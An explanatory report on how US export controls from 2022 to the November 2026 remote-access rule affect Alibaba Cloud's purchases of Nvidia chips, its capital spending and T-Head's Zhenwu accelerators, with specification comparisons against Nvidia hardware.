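# Alibaba Cloud's AI computing and T-Head chips under US export controls

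## The company and the US rules that bind it

Alibaba Cloud is the cloud computing business of Alibaba Group, the Hangzhou internet company that runs the Taobao and Tmall online marketplaces. Alibaba started it in 2009, and it is now the largest cloud provider in China. Customers rent servers, storage and databases from it. Increasingly, they also pay to use Alibaba's Qwen language models or rent machines to train and run their own. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips AI needs most. It has tightened and loosened the restrictions several times, and they now affect Alibaba as a buyer of Nvidia's chips, as a designer of chips through its subsidiary T-Head, and as a possible tenant in other companies' data centers abroad.

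Alibaba formed T-Head in September 2018 by merging C-SKY Microsystems, a Hangzhou designer of small processor cores that it had bought outright that April, with the chip team of its own research institute, DAMO Academy. The subsidiary's Chinese name, Pingtouge, is a nickname for the honey badger. The first US controls on AI chips came four years later, so those controls did not prompt its founding. But 2018 was already an anxious year, because in April Washington had cut the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE off from its American suppliers. A large cloud company also has commercial reasons to design chips. It buys processors in enormous numbers, pays the supplier's profit margin on each one, and knows its own workloads well enough to leave out features they do not use. Google and Amazon, which did not face export controls, had started designing their own chips some years earlier.

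### What the chips do and who makes them

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic in neural networks, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. It speeds this up by doing thousands of small calculations at once. Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known example, and T-Head's Zhenwu chips are also AI accelerators.

Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training produces a model from data. For a large model, this takes hundreds or thousands of chips working for weeks and exchanging intermediate results, so the speed of the links between chips matters nearly as much as the speed of the chips. Inference runs the finished model for users. Its speed is often limited by memory, because the chip has to read a large part of the model again for each new piece of text it produces. Manufacturers therefore place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked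 memory chips, right beside the processor. HBM is in short supply worldwide, as ABC News reported in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

Nvidia and T-Head design chips and leave the manufacturing to foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea or SMIC in Shanghai. Packaging firms then join the processor to its memory. To limit China's supply of accelerators, the United States has imposed controls on finished chips, memory and foundries. Its rules reach factories in Taiwan and South Korea because those factories depend on American tools and software, which is enough under US law to bring their products under export controls.

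### Chips, memory and foundries: the controls from 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issues export controls, released its first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a license to send China any chip that reached both a computing power score of 4,800 and a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. The score, which BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule narrowly covered it. The newer H100 exceeded the thresholds by a wide margin.

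The controls applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could avoid them by weakening one feature. It sold Chinese customers the A800 and then the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 that cut link speeds to 400 gigabytes per second without slowing the arithmetic that AI uses.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, published in the Federal Register on 25 October 2023, closed that gap. It dropped the link-speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip, and added lower TPP thresholds for chips with high performance for their area. The A800 and H800 could no longer be sold in China. The rule also extended the license requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they took delivery, so Alibaba could not avoid it by importing H100s through a subsidiary in Singapore.

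Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the next tier of controls began. It has 96 gigabytes of HBM and reads it at 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the standard H100. The H20 has only about 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but the gap is much smaller for inference, which memory speed often limits. This is the main reason to be wary of using TPP to measure a chip's value to a cloud company.

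In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) placed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) under export control. Every HBM product then in production exceeded its threshold of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of the stack. The control covers separate stacks but not memory already sealed into a finished processor, so it did not stop the H20. It restricts Chinese designers such as T-Head, which need separate stacks to put beside their own processors.

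In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added due diligence duties for companies that manufacture advanced chips. Some months earlier, a TSMC-made component had turned up inside an accelerator from Huawei, which the US had barred from buying such parts, and the new rule was meant to make indirect orders of this kind harder. Any logic chip made on a process of 16 or 14 nanometers or better is presumed to be a controlled data-center accelerator unless shown otherwise. The presumption does not apply to designers on BIS's approved or authorized lists. For other designers, a trusted foundry or packager outside China has to attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, with somewhat higher limits in later years for chips without HBM. The limit leaves room for a phone processor but very little for a competitive accelerator. The January 2025 rule is probably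 the most important of these rules for T-Head, because it governs what a foreign foundry may make for a Chinese customer.

The US tightened and then loosened its controls on finished chips in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that even the H20 would need a license, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion on inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration reversed that decision, and in August it agreed to grant licenses in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and few sales followed.

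### The H200 and the state of sales now

In December 2025, Trump announced a larger concession: Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government, according to ABC News. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times that of the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026. BIS previously reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless the applicant gave a strong reason for approval. It now considers them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's later Blackwell generation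 does not. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen its own cloud customers. The exporter must also list remote users from China and seven other places, including Macau and Russia.

The easier treatment covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese-owned company taking delivery anywhere else still faces a presumption of denial, so Alibaba could hope to install H200s in Hangzhou but not in its own buildings in Singapore. On a literal reading, the limit of half the American volume also prevents the weaker H20 from qualifying under the new policy, because Nvidia designed that chip for China and did not market it in the United States. The policy does not cancel licenses from 2025, however.

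In practice, few chips were delivered for months. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found in July that Washington had licensed a broader group of buyers but deliveries remained negligible. The first real shipments came in August, and Beijing rationed them. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the US allowance for each buyer was understood to be 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

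According to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba. Several large internet companies, which the report does not name, had each received about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. (The chips may have been able to get that far because US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, while Chinese import policy treats it as outside the mainland.) On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation products to China in the quarter to 25 October, that it was no longer shipping them, and that its forecast included none. She gave no reason for the halt, which covers both the H20 and the H200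 because both are Hopper chips.

For much of 2026, US policy permitted more Nvidia H200s than China let in, so US export controls alone do not explain Alibaba's shortage of Nvidia chips that year.

### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, the controls covered shipping chips across borders but did not cover using them remotely. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity over a network. BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent access to chips in Malaysia that no one could lawfully ship to it.

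A new interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026, largely ends that. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule, which is unusual for a BIS rule, and that it is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. The rule's text, quoted in Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), refers to stopping companies from "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips.

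Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the rule works. Anyone supplying advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The supplier and the data center are responsible for complying, and Alibaba needs no license to be a customer. The rule also applies if the use of the chips changes later. For example, an operator in Johor that bought chips to serve an American tenant and then leased them to Alibaba could need a license at that point, even though the original sale was lawful.

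How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP? An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 comes to about 758 chips. The White House used nearly the same rate in January 2025, when it equated 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, a figure that appears in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The same sum for other Nvidia chips, using the company's ratings without the doubling it advertises for data with many zeros, gives:

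| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | about 5,070 |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | about 2,400 |
| H100, H800, H200 | 989 | 15,824 | about 760 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 330 |

For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, or about 32 million TPP. A site at the limit has a little over a third of that, which is plenty for serving customers in one country or training smaller models, but too little for training a frontier model in a reasonable time. The H20 line in the table is mostly hypothetical, because H20s may not count toward the limit. The new control covers chips in the classifications that BIS drew up in 2022 and 2023, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just outside them.

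The rule adds up compute across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one whole. Operators therefore cannot stay under the limit simply by spreading a customer over several buildings. It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all customers from the listed countries combined. Morrison Foerster refers to compute that a site provides to "companies" from those countries, while Wiley refers to compute provided to "an entity" from one of them. Two Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would exceed the limit under Morrison Foerster's wording but not under Wiley's. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of aggregation among the key issues for industry to raise with BIS, which is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

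Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This exemption could help Alibaba's overseas shopping sites, but it would not obviously help anyone training Qwen.

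The rule also requires exporters to get a license before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a company headquartered in the United States. Alibaba Cloud runs data centers in all four of the Asian countries. When a chip's designer is not on an approved or authorized list, the rule now gives a foundry or packager fewer ways to overcome the presumption of January 2025. The remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The Korean trade press paid particular attention to this change because Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers could lose business. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes a sharp cut to the fast track that approved packagers had used for designers in third countries, meant to stop Chinese firms from ordering advanced chips through shell companies. T-Head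 is openly Chinese-owned, so the 2025 rule was already the larger obstacle for it, and the new rule mainly makes it harder to go through an intermediary.

### The military allegations

All of these rules bind Alibaba because its headquarters are in China, regardless of anything the company has done. Separately, a White House memo reported by the Financial Times in November 2025 alleged that Alibaba gave the Chinese military technical support for operations against targets in the United States, as well as access to customer data. Alibaba called the claims completely false. The evidence behind the memo has not become public, so outsiders have little basis for judging them.

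Under section 1260H of the defense authorization act for 2021, the Pentagon keeps a list of companies it considers Chinese military companies. On 13 February 2026 the government posted an updated list that included Alibaba, then withdrew it the same day without explanation, so Alibaba remained off the list for the time being. Alibaba said that there was no basis for including it and that it was not a military company. A listing would shut a company out of Pentagon contracts and damage its reputation with investors, but would not by itself stop anyone from selling it chips. BIS restricts those sales through its own Entity List.

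### Licensing and enforcement

The rules state what needs a license, but their effect has also depended greatly on how often BIS grants one, how long it takes, and how many chips cross the border without one. For example, the H200 had a published route into China from January 2026, but hardly any were delivered until August.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's admission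 carries some weight because it was awkward for Nvidia. But Huang gave no quantity, and Scott named no Chinese company in his opening statement, so neither account is evidence about Alibaba in particular.

Scott treated remote access as a way of evading or violating the controls, but the law on this point is disputed. In the November rule, BIS makes claims about the legal status of earlier data-center deployments that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable, given what BIS had been telling the industry since 2009. Stan reports that the Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions and new license requirements for countries that tolerate evasion. BIS has had little occasion to show how strictly it will apply any of this, because the first deadline for existing services is still more than two months away.

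## What Alibaba pledged and what its accounts show

On 24 February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, then about US$53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over the next three years, which it said was more than it had spent in the previous ten. Washington did not require a license for the H20 until some weeks later, so Alibaba could still expect to spend much of the money on Nvidia chips.

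At the company's cloud conference in September 2025, chief executive Eddie Wu said that Alibaba would spend more than the planned 380 billion. Two months later he called the plan "a bit conservative", according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba's Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*. Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q2 2026 earnings summary* gives a more cautious version of that month's guidance, in which spending might exceed the plan, depending on demand and the supply chain.

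In September 2026 Alibaba set a target of operating more than 20 gigawatts of data centers worldwide by 2032, according to TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026), although Wu said in November that the company might lower its long-term target.

A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Data center companies measure their sites by power because electricity and cooling limit how many chips a building can run. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts. Allowing a fifth more for cooling and other overhead, each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts. One gigawatt could therefore run about 650,000 H100s, and 20 gigawatts about 13 million. Alibaba would run far fewer because its data centers also hold ordinary servers and storage.

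Power is also an imperfect measure of computing. A chip made on an older manufacturing process usually does less work per watt, so 20 gigawatts of Chinese-made accelerators could deliver much less computing than 20 gigawatts of Nvidia's newest chips.

The two targets are very different in size. In August 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at $50 billion to $60 billion, most of it for Nvidia's equipment. That is 340 to 410 billion yuan at the June 2026 exchange rate, so Alibaba's whole three-year pledge would buy about one gigawatt at Nvidia's prices. To reach 20 gigawatts, Alibaba would have to spend far more than it has pledged or build much more cheaply with its own chips and ordinary servers, and probably both.

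### Spending since the pledge

Alibaba's financial year begins in April, so the pledge most closely matches the twelve quarters from April 2025 to March 2028, and the table covers the first six. Its figures come mainly from Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026), *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* and *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). Capital expenditure for the two September quarters comes from 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Free cash flow is roughly the cash left from running the business after paying for equipment. All amounts are in billions of yuan.

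| Quarter ending | Capital expenditure | Running total | Share of 380 billion | Free cash flow | Cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 10% | −18.8 | 33.4 |
| September 2025 | 31.5 | 70.2 | 18% | −21.8 | 39.8 |
| December 2025 | 29.0 | 99.2 | 26% | +11.3 | 43.3 |
| March 2026 | 26.9 | 126.1 | 33% | −17.3 | 41.6 |
| June 2026 | 67.7 | 193.7 | 51% | −44.7 | 48.4 |
| September 2026 | 50.5 | 244.2 | 64% | −34.5 | 61.0 |

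Halfway through the period, Alibaba had spent 64 percent of the pledged 380 billion yuan. It now needs to spend 22.6 billion a quarter to reach the total by March 2028, less than it has spent in any quarter so far. If it keeps to the average of the last two quarters, about 59 billion, it will pass 380 billion in the June quarter of 2027 and reach roughly 600 billion by March 2028. Counting the March 2025 quarter, when Alibaba made the pledge, would add about 25 billion. Wu expects investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Alibaba is therefore likely to meet the original pledge early even if it trims its later plans.

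But spending fell for three quarters in a row up to March 2026, and nearly half of the total came in the next two quarters. Few H20s or H200s were reaching China while spending was falling, so a chip shortage is a plausible cause. H200s cannot easily explain the jump in the June 2026 quarter, however, because it ended before they arrived in any number. Alibaba may have paid for some of them in advance, since its capital expenditure figure counts equipment when the company pays for it, not when it arrives.

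Alibaba attributed the 75 percent year-on-year rise in spending in the June 2026 quarter to fluctuations in procurement cycles, more CPU capacity for AI agents, and higher prices for many chip components. For the September quarter, when spending rose 60 percent, it also cited faster expansion of its computing capacity, 东方财富网 reported.

Any single quarter can mislead, because a large procurement order can fall on either side of a quarter's end. The average of the two quarters is a better guide than the 67.7 billion peak.

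Because prices rose, computing capacity grew more slowly than spending. If components cost 20 percent more than a year earlier, for example, a 75 percent rise in spending would buy only about 46 percent more equipment. Alibaba has not said how much of the increase was due to higher prices.

The demand for CPUs comes from AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. The model runs on accelerators, but CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, open web pages, run code and edit files. US controls on AI chips mostly do not cover CPUs, so Alibaba can spend more on them whatever happens to Nvidia's licenses.

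### Where the money comes from

In the June and September quarters of 2026, Alibaba's operations brought in 38.6 billion yuan of cash, about a third of what it spent on capital equipment. It had to cover the rest of that spending with savings and money from investors.

In August 2026 Alibaba raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares. 饶 reports that the company will put all of it into AI, mainly infrastructure. That is about 69 billion yuan, slightly more than its capital expenditure in the June quarter. Alibaba also took on a net 11 billion yuan of bank loans that quarter, and it issued convertible and exchangeable bonds in the previous financial year. According to *阿里最新财报* (陈, 2026), advance payments from cloud customers eased the cash outflow in the September quarter.

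Alibaba has returned less money to shareholders. In November 2025, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts Catherine Lim and Jason Zhu predicted that higher capital expenditure would probably force it to cut buybacks and dividends (Sun, 2025). Alibaba bought back only $162 million of its shares in the June 2026 quarter. It paid about $4.9 billion in dividends in the year to March 2026, then approved a dividend of about $2.5 billion.

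Alibaba has been spending cash on quick commerce, the delivery of meals and groceries within about an hour, as well as on AI. In the year to March 2026, it had a free cash outflow of 46.6 billion yuan, compared with an inflow of 73.9 billion the year before. Weaker cash flow from operations accounts for 87.3 billion of that 120.5 billion yuan change. Alibaba attributed the change to its investment in quick commerce and cloud infrastructure. By the September 2026 quarter, losses on quick commerce were shrinking. The free cash outflow for the quarter had still grown from 21.8 billion yuan to 34.5 billion in a year, mainly because of cloud infrastructure (东方财富网's *阿里巴巴第二财季资本开支同比增长60% 自由现金流净流出扩大至345亿元* (2026) gives both figures).

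Alibaba can fund its cash outflow for some time. It held 474.5 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of June 2026, before the share sale, but it also had borrowings of about 260 billion yuan in March. Wu expects cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028, as production of T-Head's chips grows. Seven more quarters of outflow at the average rate of the last two would use about 277 billion yuan, leaving Alibaba much less for anything else.

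### What the cloud business earns

Cloud revenue reached 61 billion yuan in the September 2026 quarter, up 53 percent from a year earlier. Revenue from customers outside the group grew 64 percent. 陈 notes that recurring outside revenue, which excludes sales of computing equipment, grew 67 percent, so one-off hardware deals do not explain the acceleration.

Alibaba's reported revenue from AI-related products nearly doubled in six months, from 9.0 billion yuan in the March 2026 quarter to 12.4 billion in the June quarter and 17.9 billion in the September quarter. Alibaba decides which products count as AI-related, so these figures are hard to compare with those of other companies.

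The cloud segment is also profitable. Its adjusted EBITA, Alibaba's preferred measure of operating profit, was 8.8 billion yuan in the September quarter, or 14.5 percent of revenue. But Alibaba reports the Qwen app and the teams that build its models in a separate segment, which lost 10.5 billion yuan. Together the two segments lost 1.7 billion yuan, compared with 8.2 billion in the June quarter.

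Net profit is a poor guide to Alibaba's AI spending. It fell by 75 percent in the June quarter, and Reuters' *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026) linked the company's weak adjusted profit to capital expenditure. AI costs did reduce net profit, but so did lower investment gains, a write-down of past acquisitions and a €550 million European fine. In the September quarter, net profit attributable to shareholders tripled to 64.5 billion yuan, mainly because Alibaba's investments in other companies had risen in value.

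### Can it pay back in three years?

Critics of the spending can point to the cash outflow and to falling reported revenue in the business that has to support it. Alibaba's revenue from merchants' advertising and commissions in China fell by 7 percent in the June quarter and 5 percent in the September quarter, although it would have grown by 1 percent in both without a change in how the company accounts for subsidies. 饶 argues that Alibaba still has to prove that it can use so much infrastructure heavily enough to produce lasting cash returns.

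Profits also do not yet reflect most of the recent purchases, because companies charge equipment against profit gradually, as depreciation. If the 118 billion yuan Alibaba spent between April and September 2026 all went on servers with a five-year life, depreciation would add about 6 billion yuan a quarter to costs, or two thirds of the cloud segment's current profit. Accelerators may not stay competitive for five years, and a shorter life would raise the quarterly charge.

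Wu replied to such doubts in August 2026, telling analysts that the return on AI computing was highly certain and that Alibaba would recover its capital expenditure within three years, perhaps in two and a half or even two as margins improved (界面's *阿里吴泳铭：AI算力Capex投资回报确定性非常高，Capex投入三年内回本* (2026)). Wu argues more broadly that spending in this business has to come before growth. 研外之意's *把 677 亿押进算力、回购按下暂停键，阿里赌一场三年回本* reports that Alibaba's New York shares fell by more than 5 percent on the day of the results before closing 1.3 percent up, and that UBS kept its buy rating and raised its price target.

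Alibaba has not published the calculation behind the three-year payback period, but its accounts allow a rough check. Between the June 2025 and September 2026 quarters, the cloud segment's adjusted EBITA rose by 6.4 billion yuan. Depreciation must be added back because a payback period compares the original outlay with the cash it later brings in. Depreciation for the whole group rose by about 4.9 billion yuan a quarter in the year to June 2026. If all of that increase belongs to the cloud business, the segment now earns about 11.3 billion yuan more cash a quarter, or 45 billion a year. At that rate, Alibaba would recover the 126 billion yuan it spent in the year to March 2026 in 2.8 years, which fits Wu's claim.

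The payback period depends heavily on which spending and losses are counted. Recovering all 244 billion yuan would take 5.4 years at the same rate, though much of the newest equipment had probably not started earning by September. The quarterly loss on Qwen and model development also grew by 7.3 billion yuan over the same period. Subtracting that increase, annualized, leaves a gain of only about 16 billion a year, and recovering the first year's spending would then take nearly eight years. Three years therefore looks credible for computing that Alibaba sells to customers, but not yet for its AI spending as a whole. Even the three-year estimate is favorable, because it attributes all of the cloud segment's growth to the new equipment, and some of that growth would have happened anyway.

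### What the spending figures leave out

Alibaba reports capital expenditure for the whole group, including offices and logistics. Most of it seems to go to computing. In November 2025, chief financial officer Toby Xu said Alibaba had put about 120 billion yuan into AI and cloud infrastructure over four quarters, and the group's total for that period was about 127 billion. But the company does not disclose how much it spends on Nvidia's chips, T-Head's chips, other servers and buildings, or how much it spends in China and in other countries. Since June 2026 it has reported T-Head's results as part of the cloud segment, so outsiders may have to wait for T-Head's planned stock market listing to see them separately.

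This makes the totals weak evidence about the export controls. Alibaba could spend 50 billion yuan in a quarter because it had found plenty of good chips, or because it was paying more for worse ones. A move towards T-Head chips could even lower the recorded spending, because Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin, while group accounts record a T-Head chip at roughly what it cost to make.

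Rented computing is also mostly missing from the figures. If Alibaba leases capacity in another company's data center in Malaysia, the rent is normally recorded as a running cost, not as capital expenditure. The November 2026 rule restricts such leases, so Alibaba could lose a good deal of computing power abroad without any change in its reported capital expenditure.

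## What T-Head's chips can do and who can make them

Alibaba's accounts do not separate T-Head's chips from Nvidia's, so evidence about T-Head has to come from its published specifications, its shipment counts and press reports about its manufacturers. T-Head designs several kinds of data-center chip, but only its Zhenwu line competes with the Nvidia accelerators that the US restricts.

### From image recognition to Zhenwu

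T-Head's first AI chip, the Hanguang 800, came out in September 2019 and did only inference. Alibaba said that sorting the billion product pictures merchants upload to Taobao each day took an hour on GPUs and would take five minutes on the new chip. By November 2021 the Hanguang 800 was doing most of the computing for search and recommendations during Alibaba's Singles' Day sale, according to DoNews, a Chinese technology news site. Its 192 megabytes of memory, all on the chip, suited the image-recognition models of the time. But a language model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 7 gigabytes even at 8 bits each, so the Hanguang 800 was little use for the large language models that came later.

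The Yitian 710, from October 2021, is a server CPU with 128 cores that use the Arm instruction set, as most phone processors do. It runs databases, websites and the ordinary software around an AI model, but it cannot replace an accelerator. Jessie Wu (2026), in *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip*, reports that T-Head plans two successors for the third quarter of 2027, followed by the Yitian 750, which will connect directly to Zhenwu chips.

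T-Head launched the Zhenwu 810E, an accelerator for both training and inference, on 29 January 2026. Caixin Global's *Alibaba's New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI Chip Success* (2026) identifies it as the "PPU" that Chinese state television showed in September 2025. The chip may be older still, since a roadmap in Digital Citizen's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu M890 AI chip with 144GB HBM3* dates it to the second quarter of 2024. Alibaba Cloud was already running it in clusters of 10,000 at the launch, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (2026).

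The Zhenwu M890 followed on 20 May 2026, with half as much memory again and, by Alibaba's account, three times the computing performance.

T-Head announced the Zhenwu V900 on 22 September 2026. It has 216 gigabytes of memory, exchanges data with other chips at 1,200 gigabytes per second, and handles number formats down to FP4, which stores each number in 4 bits. T-Head says the V900 has three times the performance of the M890 and that up to 500,000 of them can work in one cluster. Alibaba expects to produce and sell it from the first quarter of 2027, two quarters earlier than the date TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, reported in May.

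The new date leaves little time for delays. In August, Eddie Wu said that T-Head's "second-generation" chip, presumably the V900, would reach tape-out and production in the second half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026). After tape-out, when the designer sends the finished design to the foundry, the first wafers usually take several months to come back, and any serious fault means repeating the process.

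### The comparison with Nvidia

The table compares the Zhenwu chips with Nvidia's H20, H200, B300 (the strongest Blackwell chip) and Rubin (Nvidia's newest generation). Blank cells are figures T-Head has not published. The M890's arithmetic figure comes from *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative* (Peddie, 2026).

| Chip | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB per second) | Link speed between chips (GB per second) | Trillion 16-bit operations per second |
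|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhenwu 810E | 96 | | 700 | |
| Zhenwu M890 | 144 | | 800 | 600 (Peddie) |
| Zhenwu V900 | 216 | | 1,200 | |
| Nvidia H20 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | 148 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 989 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 | 8 | 1,800 | 2,500 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 | 22 | 3,600 | 4,000 |

The V900's memory size and link speed fall between those of the H200 and the B300. Tripling Peddie's figure for the M890 would give it 1,800 trillion operations per second, also between the two. But T-Head has not said which number format "three times" refers to, and a chip can gain much more speed in FP4 than in 16-bit arithmetic. Downing (2026), in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*, notes that Alibaba calls the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China without giving even a theoretical figure for its arithmetic speed.

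Dividing Peddie's figure by three puts the 810E at about 200 trillion operations per second, more than the H20 and less than the A100. That fits press descriptions of the 810E as comparable to the H20, though Nvidia deliberately weakened the H20.

For inference, arithmetic speed often matters less than memory speed, because the chip rereads the model for each word or word fragment. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can read the model about 57 times a second and give a single user at most about 57 word fragments a second. Each pass needs about 140 billion operations, so this uses around 8 trillion operations per second, roughly 5 percent of what the H20 can do. Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip serves many users together, because they share each reading of the model, and even more in training.

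Memory speed is therefore the most important figure missing from the table. The 810E's 96 gigabytes probably consist of six 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM2e, an older type of high-bandwidth memory that reaches about 460 gigabytes per second per stack. That would give it at most 2.8 terabytes per second, 30 percent less than the H20. The M890 uses the newer HBM3, and six stacks at full speed would reach about 4.9 terabytes per second, about the same as the H200. On this estimate, the M890 can compete with the H200 for inference, although it has only about 60 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed.

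The links between chips matter because large models do not fit on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least six 810Es, four M890s or three V900s, and users' conversations need additional memory. When several chips share each layer of a model, they exchange partial results at every layer, and all of them wait for the slowest exchange. During training, the chips also exchange data after each step to combine their corrections to the model.

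### Supernodes

A supernode is a rack-scale system that links many accelerators closely enough to work as one machine. Chinese companies have adopted supernodes partly to make up for weaker chips. Almost every major computing vendor at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 showed one, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026).

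Alibaba's current version, the Panjiu AL128, holds 128 M890s. A separate T-Head chip, the ICN Switch 1.0, passes data between them. Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance* reports that the switch can connect 64 chips at full speed, and Wccftech's *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* reports a delay of under 150 billionths of a second. Software can treat the linked chips' memory as one pool, so a program on one chip can read data held by another without packing it into network messages.

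Alibaba's system of 128 M890s has about 18 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's equivalent, with 72 B300s, has up to 21, according to Supermicro's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Alibaba's system can do less than half as much 16-bit arithmetic per second, even with 56 more chips. The extra chips, switches and cables also take up space, use power and add parts that can fail.

T-Head plans supernodes of more than 1,000 V900 chips. The 500,000-chip figure is the design limit for a cluster of many supernodes connected by an ordinary data-center network. Filling one such cluster would take nearly as many chips as T-Head had shipped in total by April 2026.

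### Moving code from CUDA

Most AI software runs on CUDA, the programming platform Nvidia has built up since 2007. Developers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch. The framework calls libraries of optimized routines, and a compiler and driver turn those into instructions for the chip. T-Head has to supply its own libraries, compiler and driver.

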